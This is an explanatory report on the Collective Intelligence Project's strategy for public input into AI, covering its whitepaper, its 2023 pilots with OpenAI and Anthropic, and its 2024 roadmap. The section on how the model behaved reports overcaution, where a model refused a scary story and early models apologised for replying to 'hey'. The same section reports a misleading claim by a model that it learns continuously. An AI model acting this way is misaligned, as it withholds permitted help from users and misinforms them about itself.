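# The Collective Intelligence Project's strategy for giving the public influence over AI

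## The founding argument and the plan for pilots, 2022 to mid-2023

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) is a US nonprofit that works on ways for the public to influence how companies and governments build and govern artificial intelligence. Its founders are Divya Siddarth, a political economist who had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at the AI laboratory DeepMind. Jasmine Wang joined them for the launch, which the three announced on the Effective Altruism Forum, an online discussion site, when they published CIP's founding whitepaper. The writer Cory Doctorow, who had already signed on as a volunteer adviser, summarised the whitepaper in Pluralistic's *The Collective Intelligence Institute* on 7 February 2023. Time reported that Huang left in September 2024 for Anthropic, one of the first AI companies to work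 with CIP.

A theory of change is an organisation's account of the steps that it expects will lead from its work to the result it wants. CIP's account starts with asking people what they want from AI and ends with a change in what AI systems do or in the rules that govern them. These systems are mostly language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and so to answer questions and hold a conversation. Developers adjust a trained model by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples or ratings. They check how it behaves with evaluations, which are repeatable tests with stated scoring criteria. A decision has legitimacy when the people it affects have reason to accept it because of how the decision-makers reached it.

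### The case against voting and markets

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) uses "collective intelligence" for any technology, procedure or institution that helps a group settle on shared goals and pursue them, including markets, elections, courts and universities. In its whitepaper, CIP argued that the existing ones have coped badly with climate change and social media and are unfit to steer AI. It said that national voting and representation yield only "crude approximations of collective values", and that markets reduce many values to cost, profit or share price. CIP was particularly worried about markets steering AI, because a market optimises for profit and a machine learning system optimises for a reward signal, and putting one narrow optimiser in charge of another could end in catastrophe.

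They said little about what makes a vote crude. Siddarth had given more of the reasoning in *The Case for Collective Intelligence @ iWORD 2022*, a talk at a conference on reimagining democracy. She argued that AI products are used far beyond any one electorate, so national regulation may leave the United States, or perhaps Europe, to set the direction for everybody. She also worried about speed. She admired how experts, outside auditors and deliberative panels had all helped shape the algorithm that matches donated kidneys to patients, but that process took ten years, which is too long for each of the many decisions an AI company makes.

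These are good reasons to want something faster and wider than a national election. They are weaker reasons to think that a survey or an online assembly captures values more accurately than an election does, and CIP did not compare them. Elections also let voters remove people from office, besides expressing their values. Siddarth granted in the same talk that democracy is, at its core, more than adding up preferences, since it is also how people fight out conflicts over values. That point counts against any substitute that only collects opinions.

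### The trilemma

The whitepaper's central idea is the "transformative technology trilemma". Transformative technologies are those very likely to change society significantly, such as birth control, air travel and the internet. They affect vast numbers of people, but a small group decides their early direction. CIP argued that people who think about governing these technologies tend to assume a trade-off between three goods: progress (more capable technology), participation (public input and self-determination) and safety (avoiding disproportionate risks). This assumption leads to three camps, each of which gives up one of the goods.

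What CIP calls capitalist acceleration gives up safety. Its adherents trust free markets to deliver progress, and the public participates by buying and investing. This path funds inventions like the gene-editing tool CRISPR but does little to stop a startup from using CRISPR on pathogens. Authoritarian technocracy gives up participation because its adherents think the public is too slow, too hard to coordinate or too likely to choose badly when the dangers are grave. CIP's examples were China's response to Covid and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis". CIP granted that technocrats may manage a pandemic well, but argued that their rule is unjust, that central planners lack the scattered information they need, and that people may refuse to comply, as the protests against China's zero-Covid policy showed. Shared stagnation gives up progress. Its adherents worry about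 climate, inequality and bias, and favor direct democracy and local production, but society ends up with too little nuclear power and too few new medicines.

CIP overstated Bostrom's argument when it wrote that the vulnerable world hypothesis "advocates for total global surveillance". *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) argues that some future invention might make mass destruction easy, and that only much stronger policing and global governance could then give civilisation general protection. That is a reason in favour of surveillance, but Bostrom said he had not settled whether surveillance would be desirable all things considered. He took the risk of totalitarianism seriously and suggested starting with modest measures, such as tracking key materials in biotechnology. CIP grouped his argument with the Chinese Communist Party's Covid policy, which makes it look easier to dismiss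 than it is.

Regulators are hard to place too. The whitepaper lists regulation and antitrust, with recent European policy as the example, among the tools of the stagnation camp, which prizes participation. The Collective Intelligence Project's later *Building the Field of Democratic AI* instead associates regulators with safety, developers with progress and civil society with participation. A regulator can care about both safety and participation, which is the problem with sorting people by the one good they supposedly put first. CIP's co-founder Siddarth also dropped the insulting names in *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, writing of "market-forward builders", "risk-averse technocrats" and "participation-centered democrats".

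The scheme leaves some people out. Each of CIP's camps sacrifices one good for another and keeps a basic amount of the third. There are six ways to do that, and the whitepaper covers three. It omits people who would halt AI development because it might kill everybody, who give up progress for safety without considering participation. It also omits people who would publish powerful models for anyone to run, who give up safety for participation. The whitepaper is inconsistent about one of the camps it does cover. In the PDF edition, technocrats sacrifice participation "for progress" in the table of contents and "for safety" in the body. Doctorow's summary uses the first wording.

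CIP proposed a "fourth path" as an alternative to all the camps, one that would secure progress, participation and safety together. The argument for it is thin. CIP reasoned that humanity is very unlikely to have already found the best ways of making collective decisions, so there must be better ones to find. That is hard to deny, but better ways would not necessarily deliver all three goods at once. The whitepaper's examples don't show that they would. Civic technologists in Taiwan used the online discussion tool Polis to find widely shared positions on which to base legislation, and the platform Gitcoin used a more democratic way of funding public goods. Both are cases of useful participation, but neither tested safety.

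CIP conceded that some trade-offs will remain. It asked only that people make them based on outcomes and good information about preferences, rather than assume in advance that they are unavoidable. On this reading, the fourth path is a reasonable research programme. CIP acknowledged that many promising mechanisms had no data behind them, and Siddarth and colleagues told the forum's readers that they put "pilots over papers".

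### A plan in two halves

One half of the plan was value elicitation, CIP's term for finding out and combining what a group of people believe, want and prefer. The whitepaper lists many methods. Quadratic voting lets people cast extra votes on the questions they care about most, at a steeply rising price. Under liquid democracy, each person can vote directly or give their vote to someone they trust. Organisers can choose the members of a citizens' assembly by lot and run it online, using software to find comments that people with opposing views agree on. A company might even replace a board member with one of these methods. CIP's first projects included a citizens' assembly on how to deploy language models and an experiment with liquid democracy in content moderation.

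The other half concerned the organisations that build technology. CIP insisted that somebody had to be able to act on collective values, not just understand them. New technologies usually come from venture-backed startups. That model suits businesses that need few assets, grow fast and answer to hardly anyone, but CIP thought it dangerous for anything a whole society depends on. It proposed the "CI corporation", which would cap investors' returns. A cap weakens the incentive to grow regardless of the consequences, and gains above it can be used for other purposes. CIP called this its first pilot and wanted several new kinds of organisation in use within 18 months.

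By mid-2023, the CI corporation had become a long-term goal. In an interview with Scott, *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*, Huang said CIP would approach it through many smaller interventions, and she called much of the work "very blue sky". The pilots on CIP's roadmap for that year all dealt with eliciting values. But by CIP's own reasoning, it still needed an institution that could act on those values. It had none of its own, so it had to work through existing ones, including AI companies.

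### The alignment assembly

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) used the term "alignment assembly" for a public input process tied to a particular decision about AI. *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, the post that introduced the idea, describes its purpose as "connecting the public to power". Power here meant the AI companies, their hardware and computing suppliers, their investors, and policymakers. CIP planned to start with OpenAI and Anthropic, in pilots in June and September 2023, and wanted results in months rather than the decades that the usual ways of finding the public good take. In Democracy Technologies' *Can alignment assemblies bring democracy to Silicon Valley*, Siddarth said CIP chose these partners because the companies were already making consequential decisions, so anyone who wanted to affect the technology had to start with them. CIP took no money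 from the developers and kept editorial control.

Huang explained the design to Scott. The organisers pick a decision they want to affect and consider whether public input would improve it. They choose whom to ask, word the question and select a tool, such as the survey platforms Polis and All Our Ideas, where participants can add statements for others to judge. Engineers, researchers and some of the participants then discuss the results at a roundtable. Huang thought well of citizens' assemblies, but found them too slow and expensive to keep up with a technology company.

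Her last question was how to get the decision-maker "to commit to implementing public input". CIP obtained a smaller commitment for its June pilot. According to CIP's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), OpenAI agreed to be a "committed audience", meaning it would take part in the roundtable, consider the findings and respond to them. It did not commit to doing anything the participants asked. A promise to respond still has some value, because the company must then either act or explain why it hasn't. A company may also accept this arrangement where it would refuse a binding vote.

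According to the same report, a key principle of alignment assemblies is to target concrete decisions. For the June pilot, CIP chose the decision of which risks to develop evaluations for. A new evaluation is specific enough for someone to act on, yet evaluations can address almost any concern. They also accumulate, so a test for bias need not displace a test for manipulation. And policymakers lacked a basis for their decisions because there was little information on how language models behave. Members of the public could hardly design such tests themselves. Andresen (2023) reports in *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* that the founders meant for the public to bring its worries and for experts to judge what was plausible to test.

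Tying public input to a decision excludes some broader questions, because a question narrow enough for an AI company to answer assumes that there will be AI companies. Huang had complained to Scott that human-centred design, in which developers consult a product's users, leaves out questions such as whether anyone should be developing these systems in this way. Yet the moderators of the June pilot removed statements on which CIP could not act, and their example was the view that humankind should not be dabbling in AI at all.

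### From a pilot to a permanent practice

The posts and interviews from this period imply a chain of five steps, and each rests on an assumption.

1. CIP gathers input from the public. It has to assume that people can form considered views on an unfamiliar technology in a short online exercise, and that the participants can speak for those whom the technology affects. The June sample was entirely American.
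2. A decision-maker answers the input. The assumption is that having to answer changes what a company does, even where the public's wishes would cost it money or delay a product.
3. The pilot shows that the method works. Siddarth told Democracy Technologies that many people in the industry think the public does not understand AI and that consulting it is impossible. A pilot can refute them by going smoothly. Whether it moved any decision is a separate matter, and the strategy needs it to.
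4. Others copy it. CIP was too small to run many assemblies, so it hoped for a "Cambrian explosion" of experiments by others, and Huang wanted to pool the results and put them before corporations and governments. This supposes that companies had held back for want of a method. They may have held back for want of a motive.
5. The practice becomes permanent. Siddarth expected that assemblies would eventually be "encouraged or mandatory", or part of fixed standards. Somebody has to issue the mandate, and the obvious candidates are legislatures and standards bodies, the slow institutions whose failings were CIP's starting point.

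The weakest part of the plan seems to be turning the public's answers into changed decisions. In her 2022 talk, Siddarth had called these "questions of power" and said that new mechanisms would need the backing of coalitions strong enough to stand up to capital and monopoly. The plan for pilots with companies has no step for building such a coalition. If a company disliked the public's answers, CIP could do little more than publish the company's reply. Governments offered another route to influence, and CIP was also working with Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which could put public input into policy without any company's permission.

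### Legitimacy and information

The Collective Intelligence Project says on its programme page, *Alignment Assemblies*, that these processes can bring out necessary information, ensure collective accountability and align decisions better with human values. This sentence combines two claims. The first is that public input makes decisions better informed. Huang told Scott that AI is in use everywhere and nobody knows all the things that other people do with it, so a few researchers in a room may not know which risks matter most. The second claim is that public input makes decisions more legitimate, because at present a small fraction of the people affected make choices with consequences for everyone.

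A consultation can inform a developer without making its decisions legitimate, or make them legitimate without informing it. A developer that only wants information doesn't need to worry much about who supplies it. Ten people who rely on a chatbot every day may teach it more than a thousand people chosen at random, and it can learn from them without giving up any power. It is also fairly easy to check whether the company learned something new. Legitimacy requires that participants are chosen fairly, that they have some say over the question, and that their answer can change the decision. A process could meet all those conditions without the developer learning anything new.

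A committed audience fits the claim about information well, since a company can learn by listening. It may not be enough for legitimacy, and it could do harm if a company presented as the public's choice something it would have done anyway. Stephen Downes raised a related concern about a later assembly on CIP's model in downes.ca's *Alignment Assembly on AI and the Commons* (2024). He agreed that traditional democratic processes fail to capture what people really think about complex issues, but worried that bypassing them gives commercial interests too much influence. Democracy Technologies judged that the early assemblies fell short of the standards for citizens' assemblies because they were online only, centred on the United States and unclear about their final effect. Siddarth did not claim that they met those standards. She said CIP could have spent ten years designing a perfect process,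 but had chosen to run pilots and improve them.

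## The 2023 pilots with OpenAI and Anthropic

CIP ran its first pilot with an AI company over two weeks in June 2023. It asked Americans which risks from language models they most wanted addressed, and OpenAI had committed to hearing the results. Later that year, CIP ran a more ambitious pilot with Anthropic. Members of the public proposed and voted on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules with the widest support.

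### Ranking risks for OpenAI

The 1,000 participants matched the US population in age, gender, income and region. CIP asked them what they wanted to make sure of "when it comes to making AI safe for the public". They answered through All Our Ideas, which began as a Princeton University research project, according to Citizens Foundation's *Wiki surveys*. The tool shows participants pairs of statements, and they pick one from each pair. They can stop whenever they like and can add their own statements, which the tool then pairs with the others. Because the software chooses the pairs, people can't easily campaign for a favourite.

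The final pool had 136 statements. CIP wrote 92 of them as seed statements, to give the first participants something to vote on, and participants wrote the other 44. Participants wrote all five of the highest-scoring statements. The top statement, which scored 67, was a wish that people fully understand what these systems are and how they work, because "over reliance on something they don't understand is a huge concern". Sufficient regulation came second with 66. A call to get rid of regulations and let AI run wild came last with 20.

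*Wiki surveys* (Salganik and Levy, 2012), the paper that introduced the tool, defines a statement's score as the estimated chance, in percent, that it beats a randomly chosen rival when a randomly chosen participant compares the two. A score of 50 means even odds, and a score of 67 means the statement wins about two contests for every one it loses. The Collective Intelligence Project explained the score as the ratio of a statement's wins to its losses, but that can't be literally right, because even the last-placed statement would then have won twenty contests for every one it lost.

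To estimate that chance, they assume that participant j attaches some value θ(j,i) to statement i, and picks it over statement k with probability Φ(θ(j,i) − θ(j,k)). Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a difference of zero gives a probability of 50% and a difference of one gives 84%. The software estimates the values from the votes, using other people's answers where a participant never saw a statement. It then averages the probabilities over all participants and all rival statements. CIP's numbers are also consistent with a plain percentage of wins, but that would overrate a statement that happened to meet weak rivals. It would also be least reliable for the participants' own statements, which were added late and compared fewer times.

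On both, the score measures priority, so CIP was wrong to describe the ranking as running from most to least "agreed-upon". A statement that everybody supports will still score low if they support most of the others more. Keeping people from getting too attached to chatbots as friends or romantic partners scored 37, among the five lowest, but participants may have cared about it a good deal and about other things more.

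CIP sorted the statements into 15 categories and compared their average scores. Oversight, understanding and governance scored highest, ahead of every specific risk. Misuse was the highest-scoring risk, and the fear that governance would be overbearing came last. CIP concluded that people care more about good governance than about any particular danger, and that they "categorically reject" a Wild West. The first conclusion fits the averages, but the second is too strong for a ranking that records only relative preferences. Participants preferred some regulation to none, but the statement that AI models are dangerous and "should be regulated like nuclear weapons" came third from last, with a score of 35.

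The format may also have favoured broad statements. Somebody worried about scams and somebody worried about biased hiring can both pick "sufficient regulations" over most rivals, while each passes over the other's specific worry. The top five are nearly all broad, and one combines fact-checking, hate speech, violence and harmful questions. CIP had written its seed statements to correspond to possible evaluations, which made many of them narrow. Citizens Foundation's *AI Risk Prioritization* (2023), an account by the organisation that supplied the platform, presents the fact that participants wrote all of the top five as proof that the public had expanded an expert agenda. If authorship made no difference, participants would take all five places about three times in a thousand, so the result is very unlikely to be luck. But participants may have written broader statements because nobody had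 asked them for testable ones.

The finding on overreliance is weaker than its first-place ranking suggests. The winning statement combines two ideas, that people should understand AI and that they should not rely on it too much, so a vote for it could reflect support for either. A separate category on critical thinking and other mental abilities, for which CIP suggested tests of overreliance, ranked twelfth of 15. Most of the detail came from a roundtable with OpenAI attended by six participants, whom CIP had picked from the first few volunteers. One compared ChatGPT to GPS, which has left people unable to find their way without it, and saw herself "falling into that same trap". Such testimony is useful for designing a test but can't establish how widespread the worry is.

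CIP had wanted to identify risks that it could turn into evaluations, but acknowledged in its report that the top concerns "tended to go beyond the scope of evaluations" and had more to do with governance and oversight. Participants' answers were mostly about who should control AI companies, which a test of a model's behaviour cannot settle. One of CIP's six recommendations was to create evaluations for overreliance. The other five were to monitor models after release, show that usage policies are enforced, share data on how people use the models, invest in public understanding and set up forums for public input.

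### From votes to a trained model

Anthropic already had a method, Constitutional AI, for training a model to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and a second model judges which better fits a principle from the list. Developers use many of these judgments to train a preference model, which scores responses, and then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well. Anthropic's employees had written the constitution for its chatbot, Claude, drawing on sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. The pilot replaced their list with one from the public.

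*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes the process. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, who used a modified version of Polis, where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on one statement at a time. Participants had to cast 30 votes before they could add a rule of their own, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 votes each (the paper gives 34). CIP then removed statements that were duplicate, hateful, unintelligible, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275.

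Polis next grouped the participants by how they had voted. It treats each person's votes as a row of numbers and uses principal component analysis to find the two directions in which the rows differ most. Those directions form a map on which people who voted alike are close together. A clustering method called k-means then divides the map into groups. It assigns each person to the nearest of several centre points, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. It found two groups, of 708 and 386 people. These add up to more than 1,002, probably because they were counted before invalid participants were removed.

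The researchers ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, a score that is high only when every group tends to agree:

GAC(s) = ∏ P(agree | g, s), multiplied over all groups g

P(agree | g, s) is the estimated probability that a random member of group g votes "agree" on statement s. The score ranges from 0, when at least one group never agrees, to 1, when everyone agrees. The researchers counted 95 distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, then added statements to the public constitution from the highest score down until it also had 95. They matched the length because they had not adapted the training method and thought it more likely to work on a list of similar size. The resulting cut-off was 0.723, above the median score of 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements passed.

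Finally, they merged overlapping statements and reworded them as instructions, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". This left 75 principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's constitution. They trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the random seed, so that any difference between the models should come from the constitutions.

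### The charge of majority rule

In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, the legal researcher Caputo (2026) objected that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority", because principles that most participants chose would govern the model even for users who reject them. He pointed out that the two groups disagreed sharply on some statements, including whether AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, and that the majority won in those cases.

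The formula is a good answer to much of this. Suppose that one group has 80% of the participants and the other 20%, and that they vote on two statements:

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | GAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 99% | 40% | 87.2% | 0.40 |
| Y | 86% | 85% | 85.8% | 0.73 |

X would win a simple vote. Group-aware consensus drops X, because most of the small group did not agree with it, and keeps Y, which is slightly less popular. The formula does not include group size. Because agreement within a group cannot exceed 100%, a product of at least 0.723 requires at least 72.3% agreement in each group, so the larger group could not have put anything into the constitution alone. Caputo's examples support this. The constitution contains no principle about marginalised communities, and Huang and colleagues list the statement about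 putting the common good ahead of individual rights among those they left out for lack of consensus.

The objection still partly holds, because up to about a quarter of a group could reject a principle that passed, and the model would apply it to them anyway. Caputo suggested that people might instead set the values of the AI they use in private. The formula also protects only the groups that the software finds. If 5% of each of two groups object to a statement for the same good reason, such as a disability, the statement still scores 0.90. The score also depends on the number of groups. If 90% of every group agree with a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups, which passes, but 0.66 with four, which fails.

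The cut-off is given to three decimals, but there were too few votes to make it that precise. A statement received at most 139 votes on average, perhaps 50 of them from the smaller group, and chance could easily move that group's share by five points. If Y lost five points in the small group, it would score 0.69 and miss the cut-off.

A larger problem with a consensus filter is that it removes the questions people disagree about. The organisers had tagged eight of their 21 seed statements as potentially controversial. At most one of these, on conspiracy theories, is reflected in the constitution. The rest are missing, including statements that AI should protect free speech, respect non-Western perspectives and act in support of democracy. Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) instead has principles such as choosing the response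 with "the most good qualities" and the one that is "most acceptable". Users will still ask the model about the contested questions, and its answers will depend on its other training, which the developers control.

The filter also discards shared opposition. Very few participants agreed that "AI should have emotion", which is useful for a developer to know, but a rejected statement does not become a rule against what it proposes. Polis also doesn't record how much participants care about each statement, and it lets them agree with everything. The public constitution is therefore an unordered list, and the researchers left it to the model to resolve conflicts between principles. All Our Ideas makes participants choose between good things, which shows their priorities but not what they agree on.

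### How the model behaved

Huang and colleagues judged that about half of the concepts in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid.

The models differed less. They were small models from 2023, so their scores are no guide to current ones, but comparing them is still informative. Changing the rules did not visibly reduce ability. The public model scored 72.3% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and 85.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 72.4% and 85.2% for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question does not contain enough information, the public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions, with especially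 large reductions for disability and physical appearance. The researchers suggest that the accessibility principles explain the result for disability. The emphasis on impartiality could also explain some of it, since the unbiased answer in such cases is usually that one can't tell. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), the post that announced the results, calls the difference clear but small.

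On questions from US opinion surveys, the model trained on Americans' principles gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. The researchers attributed this to the model declining more often to give an opinion. People may well want a chatbot that stays out of politics, so this need not be a failure.

Human raters talked to two models at once and picked the response they preferred, and the researchers turned the win rates into Elo scores, the system used to rank chess players. On harmlessness, the public model scored 0 and the model trained on Anthropic's constitution scored 22. The table in the paper labels this row "Harmfulness", which would make the public model the better one, but the text calls it harmlessness. The text is probably right, since a higher Elo score means that raters preferred a model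 more often, and the researchers themselves read the gap as slightly favouring the second model. The gap is small, equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons, and Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant". Anthropic's earlier post reported no significant difference.

These tests do not measure whether the model followed its constitution. The researchers had no way to measure that directly, so they gave examples. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, which fits the public's wish for objectivity. The other model declined to take a view. Other examples are less favourable. The public model refused to tell a scary story about death, apparently because of a principle favouring the response that is "least scary". The people who agreed with that principle may not have been thinking of ghost stories. When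 asked whether it could learn new things, the public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to be continuously learning, while the other model correctly said that its knowledge came from its initial training. The researchers count the public model's answer as agreement with a principle about learning from mistakes, but it also misleads the user, and the same constitution has several principles about honesty. At CIP's roundtable with OpenAI, one participant had been surprised to learn that chatbots do not generally learn from their conversations.

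Later work gives some reason to doubt that models follow such lists closely. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small open model on Anthropic's 58 principles, then had another model judge whether its responses fitted each principle better than the original model's. On average across the principles, the trained model won only 45.5% of the comparisons, worse than chance. It did best on rules about what to avoid, winning 63% on not being aggressive, and badly on many that described what to aim for, winning 26% on being friendly. The public constitution leans towards principles that describe what to aim for, so it may have the same problem. But the study did not test this directly, because it used a different model, a simpler training method and Anthropic's list.

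### What the organisers decided

In both pilots, the organisers' choices shaped the answers. They wrote the question and the seed statements, and CIP decided what to remove. CIP removed the objection to AI itself from the OpenAI pilot, so the ranking could not show how many people shared it.

The published lists suggest that the seed statements made a material difference to the final constitution. At least nine of the 21 are recognisable in it, and five of those nine came from Anthropic's own principles. Huang and colleagues thought a material difference unlikely, since only the first few voters were especially likely to see the seed statements. Anthropic gave one of the nine, the principle on "human rights to freedom, universal equality, fair treatment, and protection against discrimination", as an example of how the public's list resembled its own, but the organisers had written it. Although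 participants did vote for it, and voted other seed statements down, some of the overlap between the two constitutions was there from the start.

They also screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants in the Anthropic pilot had to have discussed it with friends or family in the past month and read news about it in the past four months. Trials without this filter had produced confused and off-topic statements. The researchers argued that the filter should not bias the sample much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But hearing of ChatGPT is a much weaker requirement than reading about generative AI and discussing it. The filter probably improved the quality of the suggestions, but it weakened any claim that the constitution came from the American public, because it excluded people who do not follow AI news but will still be affected by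 AI.

Some of the most important choices were technical. Anthropic used the same training prompts for both constitutions, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have had no bearing on those prompts. A model can't learn much from a principle about accessibility, for example, if no prompt raises the subject. The first versions of both models were also trained too heavily toward harmlessness, and answered "hey" with an apology for their previous responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight, and was surprised by how much difference it made. Participants hadn't voted on that setting, and CIP's researchers could hardly have chosen it on their own, since the joint team doubted that it could have trained the models at all without working closely with the people at Anthropic who had developed the method.

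## What the input changed, and the 2024 roadmap

The pilots gave the companies usable input, with a ranked list of worries for OpenAI and a set of principles for Anthropic. CIP's theory of change depended on the companies acting differently as a result. OpenAI replied politely but made few commitments, and Anthropic added one principle to a commercial model. In March 2024, CIP published a strategy that went well beyond public input.

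### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI kept its promise as a committed audience. It attended the roundtable, sent the poll to some ChatGPT users and wrote a two-paragraph response, which the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) printed in its October 2023 report. OpenAI answered some of CIP's six recommendations more directly than others.

| Recommendation | What CIP had in mind | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|
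| Monitor models after release | Published plans for tracking harms such as scams and disinformation | A general statement that it was dedicated to understanding these effects |
| Create evaluations for overreliance | Tests of, for example, how often users accept false information from a model | Agreement that more thorough evaluation was needed |
| Show that usage policies are enforced | Published totals of misuse cases and the action taken | None |
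| Share data on how people use the models | A breakdown of uses, for researchers and governments | A general statement about sharing insights, with no mention of usage data |
| Invest in public understanding | Plain explanations of how chatbots work | A pointer to existing blog posts |
| Set up forums for public input | Continuing processes tied to real decisions | A pointer to its grants for ten teams working on public input and to its network of outside testers |

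The only specific gap OpenAI acknowledged was on overreliance. It did not say who would build an evaluation or when, and it noted that it had already discussed the risk in the GPT-4 system card, published three months before the pilot. If OpenAI later built such an evaluation, the pilot would deserve only part of the credit.

OpenAI's response did not address enforcement, although CIP had given the company a specific reason to do so. Judges in Pakistan, Colombia, Britain and elsewhere had used ChatGPT in writing decisions, while OpenAI's policy prohibited high-risk government decision-making. A duty to respond does little if the company can choose which points to answer. CIP could have asked OpenAI to accept or reject each recommendation and give a reason, which would have left the company in full control of its products. Andresen had also written on OpenAI's forum that the results would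 inform the criteria for releasing models, but the response does not mention those criteria.

### One principle in Claude 3

CIP greatly overstated the result of the Anthropic pilot in its 2024 strategy, *A Roadmap to Democratic AI*, which said that the version of Claude released on 4 March 2024 "was based on the constitution we created". Anthropic's technical document on those models, *The Claude 3 Model Family*, says that most of Claude's principles were the same as those the company had published in May 2023. The public's constitution had 75 principles, and Anthropic had added one principle from the public process, which tells Claude to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities.

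Even one principle is a real change, and it is the clearest case from the pilots of public input reaching a product. Anthropic credited the principle with reducing the model's reliance on stereotypes, which fits the pilot's finding that the public model showed much less bias about disability. A thousand members of the public had apparently noticed something that Anthropic's employees overlooked. That supports CIP's claim that public input makes decisions better informed. It is much weaker support for the claim about legitimacy, because Anthropic chose which principle to adopt.

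The error matters because CIP was using the result to persuade others. In the roadmap, CIP suggested that other AI companies could "expand, scale, and implement this approach". A company that checked would have found that Anthropic had not adopted the approach for its own product.

### Governments and other partners

Unlike OpenAI, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs is part of a government that voters can remove. But the result the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) recorded for its August 2023 assembly with the ministry is that it "formally identified public preferences" for policy on generative AI. That is the first step in CIP's chain, and a ministry can stop there as easily as a company can.

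Most of the other results CIP listed for 2023 are of the same kind. Delegates to the Summit for Democracy, in a process with the US State Department, found points of consensus on AI governance. An assembly that CIP supported at Creative Commons, which publishes widely used copyright licences, went a little further and produced six principles for how the organisation should respond when developers train AI on licensed work.

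CIP's most direct effect on a public institution seems to have been in Britain, where it worked as an expert adviser to help the government's AI Safety Institute set up a team on AI's effects on society and democracy. This is evidence that CIP could influence a government, but not that the public could do so through CIP.

### What the roadmap proposed

CIP set three goals for 2030. The first was for people's ability to make decisions together to begin to keep pace with AI, partly through using AI to translate, moderate discussions and find common ground. The second was for continuing public input to govern important AI systems, and for people to be able to opt out of those systems. The third was to restructure the organisations that develop AI, so that nobody monopolises data or computing power and the public interest can "actually compel action". The 2023 plan for pilots had lacked that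 last element.

The roadmap also gives six priorities for 2024:

1. Advance collective fine-tuning, which means training models on the preferences of a group, as in the Anthropic pilot. CIP was working on an open-source version of the training method so that others would not need Anthropic's engineers.
2. Find other points at which the public could affect a model. Members of the public might help design the tests that determine whether a company releases it, or sit on "evaluation juries" that decide what should happen after a serious incident.
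3. Bring open-source developers together with people who work on democratic processes. CIP argued that letting anyone use a model does not give them a say in how it develops.
4. Hold alignment assemblies in five more regions, especially where many people do the low-paid work of labelling AI training data.
5. Build AI tools for public deliberation.
6. Experiment with new institutions for developing AI.

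Most of this would improve how people give input. The power to compel appears mainly in the sixth priority and the release-test proposal, and CIP admitted that experiments with institutions were less straightforward than the rest. CIP described itself as "an R&D lab at heart", which helps explain the focus on input.

CIP also wrote that public input is "necessary but not sufficient for democratization", because a democratic system has to be good for people as well as consult them. The pilots support the claim that input is not sufficient. Whether input is necessary depends on the aim. CIP suggested in the same chapter that commitments by AI companies to cap their profits might improve people's lives more than democratic input would. If so, AI could benefit people without their input, though the result would be hard to call democratic.

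The institutional proposals differ in whose cooperation they need. An AI company would have to agree to a permanent stakeholder council, which would represent the public inside the company. CIP based the idea on the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, and on a permanent citizens' council in Belgium. Some members would come from a broad sample of the public, while others would volunteer or have relevant expertise. The proposal covers how to choose the members but not what they could decide. A data cooperative, whose members jointly control how developers use their data, would have some bargaining power if enough people joined. Public AI, in which a government pays for data, computing power or models, would not need a company's consent, but it would need a lot of public money.

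CIP returned to company governance in the paper "Shared Code". In *Democratizing AI*, a short note introducing the paper, Schneider wrote that he had joined CIP to go one step beyond its work with OpenAI and Anthropic and bring democracy "into companies themselves". *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research, concludes that efforts to democratise the governance of AI alignment do not seem to have been "meaningfully adopted", although major companies have explored them.

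### How much power the public had

The main objection to CIP's pilots is that a company can choose what to ask the public and then ignore the answer. The Odyssean Institute, which promotes its own method of public deliberation, made similar criticisms of both OpenAI's grants for public input and CIP's work with Anthropic. It compared OpenAI's programme to market research because participants only advise the company, which keeps the power to decide. It also pointed out that a constitution affects only part of a model's training, so the public had no say in the rest.

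Both points are fair. The Institute's evidence that participants did not understand language models is weaker. One statement it cited was that AI should "say when it doesn't know", but this is a sensible thing to ask of a chatbot, and OpenAI's own rules for its models include expressing uncertainty.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact way to state the objection. It grades a decision by how much power over it an organisation has given to a democratic process.

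| Level | How the decision is made |
|---|---|
| 0 | The organisation decides alone. |
| 1 | A democratic process informs the organisation, which chooses when to hold it and what to ask. |
| 2 | The process produces a finished decision. It takes effect unless the organisation amends or vetoes it by a procedure or criteria set in advance. |
| 3 | The result is binding, as long as it is feasible and within the agreed question. |
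| 4 | Binding processes start automatically under stated conditions, such as the planned release of a new model. |
| 5 | A system of democratic checks and balances also decides when and how to use such processes. |

Ovadya and colleagues treat the Anthropic pilot as a move from Level 0 to Level 1. The OpenAI pilot belongs at Level 1 too, although CIP chose the question and OpenAI had promised to respond.

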